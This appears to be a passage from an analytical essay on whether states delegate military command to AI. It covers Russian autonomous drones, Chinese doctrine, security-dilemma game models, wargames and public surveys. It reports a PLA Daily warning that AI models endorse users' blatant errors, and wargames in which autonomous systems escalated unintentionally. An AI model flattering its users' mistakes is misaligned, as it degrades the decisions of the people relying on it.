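Even perfect knowledge of the hardware would not have shown what the Soviet Union intended. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had no need to launch on a doubtful warning. The United States, according to Blair, also feared being unable to retaliate, so it authorized some commanders in advance to do so. If either country had launched missiles after its capital was destroyed, an observer couldn't have told whether a general or a machine had ordered the launch.

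### Russia and Ukraine: drones that choose, officers who plan

The strongest public evidence of autonomy in 2025 and 2026 comes from wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published its analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone used on the Sumy front. The agency said the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone's computer is an AI module from the US company Nvidia on a Chinese board, and that Russia has sent the drones out in groups of two to about six.

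At that point the evidence showed what the V2U could do, but not how much of that Russia let it do. Espreso reported that an operator could also control it through a mobile phone network. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautioned that the hardware would find and engage Ukrainian forces only if its models were well trained.

Later wreckage gave stronger evidence. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but CSIS reports that those from October and November had no modem or any other external link. Without a link, nobody can approve a drone's choice of target in flight. Russia could still have loaded a fixed target before launch, but that fits poorly with software trained to recognise vehicles and people.

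CSIS also describes seven V2Us that detected a crowd of vehicles and civilians in May 2025, left their planned route, circled, and attacked. This is weaker evidence than the missing modems because drones recovered in the following weeks could still receive an operator's commands.

Video can also mislead. ZALA, the Russian maker of the Lancet attack drone, said the Lancet had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that software was steering the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human pilot.

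CSIS concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon. But in its paper on redefining autonomy, also from 2026, CSIS writes that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The two judgements are easier to reconcile if "end-to-end" means that a drone receives only a goal and works out everything else for itself, because a drone can fall short of that and still choose whom to kill.

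None of this shows that software commands Russian troops. An officer still had to decide to send the drones to Sumy. Suppose an analyst assigns a probability of 0.30 to each of two claims, that the V2U picks its own targets and that software makes the decisions at Russian headquarters. If the drone is 20 times as likely to lack a modem when it picks its own targets as when it doesn't, the missing modem raises the estimate for the first claim to 0.90. The modem is about equally likely to be missing whether or not software makes the decisions at headquarters, so the estimate for the second claim stays near 0.30.

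There is little direct evidence of how far Russia has delegated command to AI. In April 2025 Vladimir Putin prioritised putting domestically produced AI into automated command systems, and a draft Russian law on AI would exempt defence altogether. Russia is also building Svod, a battlefield management system modelled on Ukraine's successful Delta. These are plans and purchases, and they are consistent with using AI to support commanders' decisions as well as with delegating decisions to it.

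Researchers know more about Ukraine, because its forces talk to them. Ukraine's Delta system combines feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' messages, and tracks whose drone is where. Software that helps drones navigate and recognise targets is already routine. But CSIS reports that a typical strike by one small piloted drone on either side takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. That is fairly good evidence against formal delegation in such strikes, but it doesn't show how carefully the commander reviews each one, and it doesn't cover larger operations.

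### China: what the army writes and what it buys

Analysts studying China have many documents but almost no wreckage of Chinese weapons to examine. Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used in every part of war. The Japanese defence researcher Iida (2022) found that these writers assumed AI would command and make decisions alongside human officers, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

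The army's official newspaper, PLA Daily, takes a firmer line. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over those years, so the share of them that gave a human this role grew only from about 5% to 6%.

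China would probably print such articles whether it was limiting AI's role in command or delegating command to it, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Lim reads them as evidence of an institution's commitment, not of its sincerity. Officers may also be using them to defend their own jobs. The newspaper's complaints are somewhat more informative than its slogans. The South China Morning Post reported a PLA Daily article warning that AI models tend to endorse even their users' blatant errors, which erodes the quality of command decisions. An army that worries about this is at least thinking about officers who consult AI, which suggests decision support more than replacement.

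Liu, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, reports that the same newspaper ran a commentary in April 2026, after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, that urged faster adoption of AI.

Procurement evidence points further towards delegation. Lim summarises a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military purchase requests. They found requests for prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and decision support, and suggested that leaders who don't trust their "weak and inexperienced" officers may use software to compensate. But a request for a prototype doesn't show that a system is in use. Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) finds a gap between what the army has demonstrated and what people expect it to deploy.

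Staffing is nearly useless as an indicator in China at the moment, because purges have emptied senior posts whose vacancy might, in another country, suggest that software had taken over the work. By one estimate that Lim cites, barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent holders, and the chief of the Joint Staff Department, who oversees operational planning, has not been replaced since his removal in January 2026. The purges also give Xi Jinping a reason to be cautious about delegating command to AI. Lim argues that frightened officers inflate their reports on readiness, and that software fed those reports will reproduce the false information.

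Open sources establish that China is buying AI to support command and that its army says people will make the decisions. They don't show whether those people examine the software's output, so an analyst's estimate for China should stay close to their initial one.

### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Analysts have to pass an estimate like 0.46 to a leader, who may be relying on different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how British leaders and intelligence services judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how their American counterparts judged Soviet intentions during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, above all their own impressions of the other side's leaders. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had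 the staff and methods to count.

Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and came away believing he could rely on Hitler's word, while British intelligence was tracking German rearmament. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev through their summits, while US intelligence was still focused on Soviet forces. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain but served Reagan well, so neither personal impressions nor intelligence about military forces is reliably better evidence.

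Three periods are a small sample, and Yarhi-Milo chose cases with unusually rich archives. But the pattern fits other evidence. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet officers studied satellite photographs of American missile silos, saw that the silos were lightly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles were for a first strike.

Both habits would mislead A. Its president might meet B's, hear a convincing promise that people will always decide, and lower the estimate to 0.10, even though B's president may not know what happens on a night shift. Its intelligence service would count B's drones and servers, and so learn a lot about B's weapons but little about how approvals are given. Neither would be inclined to study what B's brigades did during two hours of jamming.

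A's analysts could reduce the problem by giving the president the likelihood ratio for each sign alongside the final figure. If the president wants to count the summit promise as evidence, someone can ask how much more likely a restrained leader would have been to make it than a delegating one.

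## Responding to uncertainty without starting a spiral

A's president now has an estimate of 0.46 for the probability that software makes the decisions in B's headquarters. Letting A's own software decide more is the obvious precaution, but it could start a spiral if people are in fact still making B's decisions. B's analysts will notice that A has sped up, and they may conclude that A has handed its decisions to software, as A wrongly suspected B of doing.

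### Why a precaution can look like a threat

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described the general problem that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the foreign secretary was half right, because Germany had built its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed Germany already was to them.

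Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), explains how such moves build on one another in what he called the spiral model. Each government knows that its own preparations are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival responds with its own preparations, the government takes them as proof of hostility. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser argued that the security dilemma can lead two governments that want only security into a spiral even when both act rationally.

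Jervis argues that the security dilemma nearly disappears when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Forts, for example, can't be used to invade another country. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, and they get a warning if one of them starts buying the weapons it would need for an attack.

When militaries use AI in command, attack and defence look alike, because software that plans a counterattack can also plan a first strike. A state that keeps humans in charge of decisions also looks the same from outside as one that has delegated them to AI, and it can start delegating without warning.

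### The one-third threshold

A simple game shows how little evidence it can take to start a spiral. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to A.

| | B is restrained | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A stays restrained | 4 | 0 |
| A delegates | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best for A because neither side has to fear a war that software starts by mistake. The worst outcome for A is to be the only side showing restraint, because its officers would face a faster enemy.

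Let *p* be the probability that B has delegated. Staying restrained is worth 4(1 − *p*) to A, and delegating is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Restraint is at least as good if

4 − 4*p* ≥ 3 − *p*,

which means that *p* can be at most one third.

| A's estimate of *p* | Value of staying restrained | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| 0.46 | 2.16 | 2.54 |

When its estimate is 0.30, A stays restrained by a narrow margin. A single ambiguous sign, that B's headquarters respond within minutes, raises the estimate to 0.46 and makes delegating A's best choice. If A's pledge was conditional, A may even claim to be keeping its word.

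Suppose B was restrained all along, has the same payoffs, and also started with an estimate of 0.30. It sees A's headquarters respond within minutes, raises its estimate to 0.46, and delegates too. A's analysts soon find better evidence that B is delegating, and this time they are right, so they will probably feel vindicated. Each state ends up with 2 when it could have had 4, and neither is likely to discover that the first step was a mistake.

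### Which game describes AI in command

If the value to A of delegating alone rises from 3 to 5, restraint is never A's best choice, whatever its analysts report about B. If B is restrained, A gets 5 by delegating and 4 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by holding back.

Game theorists call the first version a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit for fear that the others will. The version with the 5 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis notes that cooperation can make sense even in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. But each player can reward restraint or punish delegation only if it knows what the other did last time, and A can't find that out.

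Two of A's advisers may therefore spend a meeting arguing about B's intentions when they really disagree about whether that number is 3 or 5. An adviser who thinks the number is 5 would want to delegate even if B proved that it was restrained.

There are arguments for both numbers. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, sees military competition moving towards control over decision-making. If that is right, a state with fast software could defeat a restrained rival before its officers had agreed on a response, and 5 might be too low. The case for 3 is that the same software could misread a radar return and start a war that A didn't want. A quick victory is also worth little against an enemy that can still fire nuclear missiles.

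The value of being restrained alone is also open to dispute. In a wargame run by two US research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, experts considered safety rules to stop uncrewed vehicles from colliding with Chinese ones. Breaking Defense (2024) reported their conclusion that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated. In A's game, this would mean that being restrained alone was worth more than 2. A should then stay restrained however likely B was to delegate, as long as delegating alone was still worth only 3. But a rule against collisions also protects the drones of the side that follows it, whereas slow approval could lead A to lose some of its own.

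No single game is likely to describe all of A's decisions. For a planned strike on an ammunition depot, 3 seems generous, but for the first hours of a war, 5 is much easier to believe. A's staff should fill in a separate table for each kind of decision.

An assessment should also cover every combination of the two sides' choices, including the one in which neither acts. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but it left out the case in which neither did. A staff paper that covers only whether A will be ahead of B in command software, behind it or level with it also leaves out the case in which neither builds it.

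### Whether to assume the worst

In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can't be confident that their rivals have peaceful intentions. Plans for using force are secret, and the few people who know them can lie. In his view, a rival's political system is also a poor guide, because democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Great powers rarely cut their forces by much, because doing so may leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. Even a correct judgment of a rival's intentions can become outdated when the rival's leaders or circumstances change.

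Rosato regards the resulting competition as a tragedy, but his argument gives cautious planners a good defence. If A can't rule out that B is delegating, preparing for it seems prudent. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, covers four periods that historians have cited as examples of trust between great powers, including the end of the Cold War. Rosato finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security anyway.

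Rosato's point about secrecy applies even more strongly to command than to weapons. But it shows only that A can't be certain that B is restrained, and in the Stag Hunt A needs to be only two-thirds confident. Whether A can be that confident depends on the evidence, and a general argument against certainty doesn't settle it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A should delegate even if it is certain that B is restrained, so Rosato's argument isn't needed.

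Andrew Kydd, one of four scholars who replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015), had already set out a way to build confidence. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he recommends small conciliatory steps, as Osgood does, but adds that each step has to be risky enough that a state planning to exploit its rival wouldn't take it. One of his main examples is Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s, which persuaded many Western officials that Soviet aims had changed.

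A could try this by admitting neutral observers to one border headquarters for a week and inviting B to do the same. Suppose a restrained B is three times as likely to accept as a delegating one. If B accepts, A's estimate that B is delegating falls from 0.46 to 0.22, well below the threshold. Kydd's method depends on the rival seeing the step and understanding the risk, so A should choose something like a visit rather than an order to its own officers, which B can't see.

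Others think restraint invites exploitation. Jervis's 1976 book contrasts the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which an aggressor tests any state that looks weak, and each concession leads to a new demand. The usual examples are 1914 for a spiral and the 1930s for failed deterrence. In the deterrence model, B learns from A's pledge that A's headquarters will be slow, and so has a reason to attack quickly. Firmness deters an aggressor but frightens a state that only wants security, and A doesn't know which kind of state B is.

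The same threat can make people less willing to use force and more willing to arm. In the experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz on an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, 54% of the first British public sample supported using missiles or strike aircraft after a vague Russian warning, but only 45% did after an explicit nuclear threat. Respondents who read the explicit threat also saw Russia as more dangerous and were more willing to raise defence spending significantly, which made an arms race more likely.

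### What wargames have found

The best-known wargame on this subject appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The fighting escalated until people died, and after that "it was a different game", Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The designers had wondered whether machines might just destroy one another without anyone caring much. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

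Players also signaled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. A state that switches its weapons to a more automatic mode may be sending a message, but its rival may read the switch as preparation for an attack.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment that comes closer to A's problem. In two games in 2023, CSIS randomly assigned 29 people with at least ten years of experience in national security to two groups. Both groups advised "Green State" in a crisis with "Purple State", a nuclear rival that was threatening Green's ally. Only one group knew how far Purple had adopted AI across its security institutions, and everything else was the same.

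| What CSIS compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Early responses to the crisis | No significant difference |
| Choice of military targets | No significant difference |
| Players' ratings of nuclear risk | No significant difference |
| Response to large conventional attacks | More aggressive when Purple's AI was unknown |

Players who lacked the information argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping a hard conventional strike would make up for what they didn't know. In the opening round, 60% of their choices had been moderate measures to probe Purple, compared with 36% in the other group. Both groups sought direct contact with Purple's leaders, and CSIS concluded that AI did not set off a security dilemma in the early rounds.

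The groups were too small to support that reassuring conclusion. With about 15 people in each, even a large difference could go unnoticed. If 30% of one group and 60% of the other favoured a forceful response, a standard test would miss the difference more than half the time. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if the groups did not differ, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

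The game also could not show a spiral, because its designers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did. It therefore could not test whether a milder response would have calmed Purple.

Software may also be less aggressive than the people it replaces. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports on a single game about Taiwan in which a human team repeatedly escalated against China, while an AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. But results with one AI model may not hold for another. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested several leading models in simulated nuclear crises and found systematic differences in their behavior. If B did delegate, A would want to know which model B was using.

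Wargames have small samples and variables that nobody can control, and they give players "a strong bias toward action", as War on the Rocks notes. People who have given up a day to play out a crisis want something to happen, and they aren't risking their careers or their cities.

Such games are still useful for finding possibilities that planners hadn't thought of, such as using autonomy settings as signals. But they don't measure how often a real government would respond that way, so A shouldn't take a probability from them.

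### What surveys have found

Surveys reach far more people but require much less of them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reported that strong support roughly doubled, to 25%.

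The spiral model would predict this change, and a government that wanted to delegate could produce it by accusing its rival. But the question was about weapons, not command. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a February US poll in which 79% said a person should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Many Americans evidently want to match a rival's technology and also keep people in charge of it.

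*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but necessary. In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with greater support. These correlations don't show that fear of a rival causes support for delegation, but they are consistent with the Gallup result.

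Schwartz and Horowitz tested more directly how people react when a rival automates a decision. In the first public sample, adding automation to Russia's explicit nuclear threat raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points but did not significantly raise support for military spending. Among 117 members of Parliament, automation did not significantly change the perceived risk of an accident, though it made them about nine points less willing to cross Russia's line. Unlike a leader at 0.46, these respondents had no reason to doubt that the automation was real.

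### Waiting for a second source

When its estimate reaches 0.46, A could look for another sign before changing how its headquarters work. Stanislav Petrov was similarly cautious in September 1983, when he was the officer on duty and a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. He judged that the computer was wrong and didn't report an attack to his superiors.

Suppose A looks for an independent sign as strong as the first. If the sign appears, A's estimate rises to 0.63 and A delegates. If not, the estimate falls to 0.22 and A stays restrained. Choosing with this information is worth 2.68 on average, compared with 2.54 for delegating at once. But A stays restrained while it waits, which is worth only 2.16. If the payoffs build up evenly over time, waiting is worthwhile as long as it takes up no more than about a quarter of the crisis, or about two and a half days of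 a crisis that A expects to last ten.

The payoffs might not build up evenly over time. If B's advantage lies in the first hour, A could lose the war while waiting. The second source may also repeat the first one's mistake. For example, the Soviet computer program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it data that tended to confirm what they already believed, and this bias contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

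### Hotlines and declared decision times

A could call B and ask, but B would give the same assurance whether or not it had delegated command decisions to machines. A hotline is more useful for a specific event, such as a drone accidentally crossing the border, because B can offer details that A can check.

A phone call can only help if someone answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Even if someone does answer, when B has delegated decisions to software, that officer may not know why the software acted, or may not be able to find out before it acts again.

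The two states could also declare minimum decision times, such as two hours before answering a border incident with force. This gives both leaders time to talk and makes response times more informative. In the earlier estimate, a restrained B responded within minutes 40% of the time. Suppose the declaration cuts this to 10%, while a delegating B still responds within minutes half the time. A slow response would then lower A's estimate of the probability that B has delegated from 0.30 to 0.19. A delegating B could still make its software wait, but it would give up speed by doing so.

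If A declares that it will wait two hours before responding to an attack, B knows how long it has and may try to win in 90 minutes. A would have to exempt defence against incoming missiles from the delay, and either side could break the rule as soon as it expected to gain by doing so.

### Keeping people in charge under attack

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive a rival's betrayal doesn't have to act on the first ambiguous sign. In A's game, this means improving A's outcome when A is restrained and its rival isn't.

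| Value to A of being restrained alone | Highest *p* at which A should stay restrained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 |

Raising that value from 0 to 1 keeps A restrained at 0.46, even if A learns nothing more about B. But if delegating alone is worth 5, no value in the table makes restraint the better choice.

A could raise the value with backup systems that let people keep deciding after an attack, such as spare headquarters, several independent radio links and a published order of succession among commanders. The United States did this for nuclear retaliation. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command plane called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could take over if the ground headquarters was destroyed. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, Looking Glass was meant to survive a surprise attack, but it relied on a person throughout.

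Backups matter more if rivals plan to attack command systems. In the CSIS games, players who knew about Purple's AI discussed striking the decision-making part of Purple's network, partly to slow the crisis down. Against a state that keeps humans in command, such a strike would kill the people who might have stopped the war. Hidden weaknesses in command systems are also dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which some teams could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack.

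Spare headquarters are expensive, and A would have to train their crews as carefully as its main staff, because a tired colonel in a bunker may approve whatever a local copy of the software proposes. The new bunkers may also alarm B, which could see them as preparation for a war that A means to start. Jervis points out that Hitler, like France, built a line of forts, and that strong defences can free a state to attack elsewhere. A can reduce the risk of alarming B by announcing the bunkers before B finds them and by leaving its strike forces unchanged, since a state planning a surprise attack would probably want secrecy and more aircraft.
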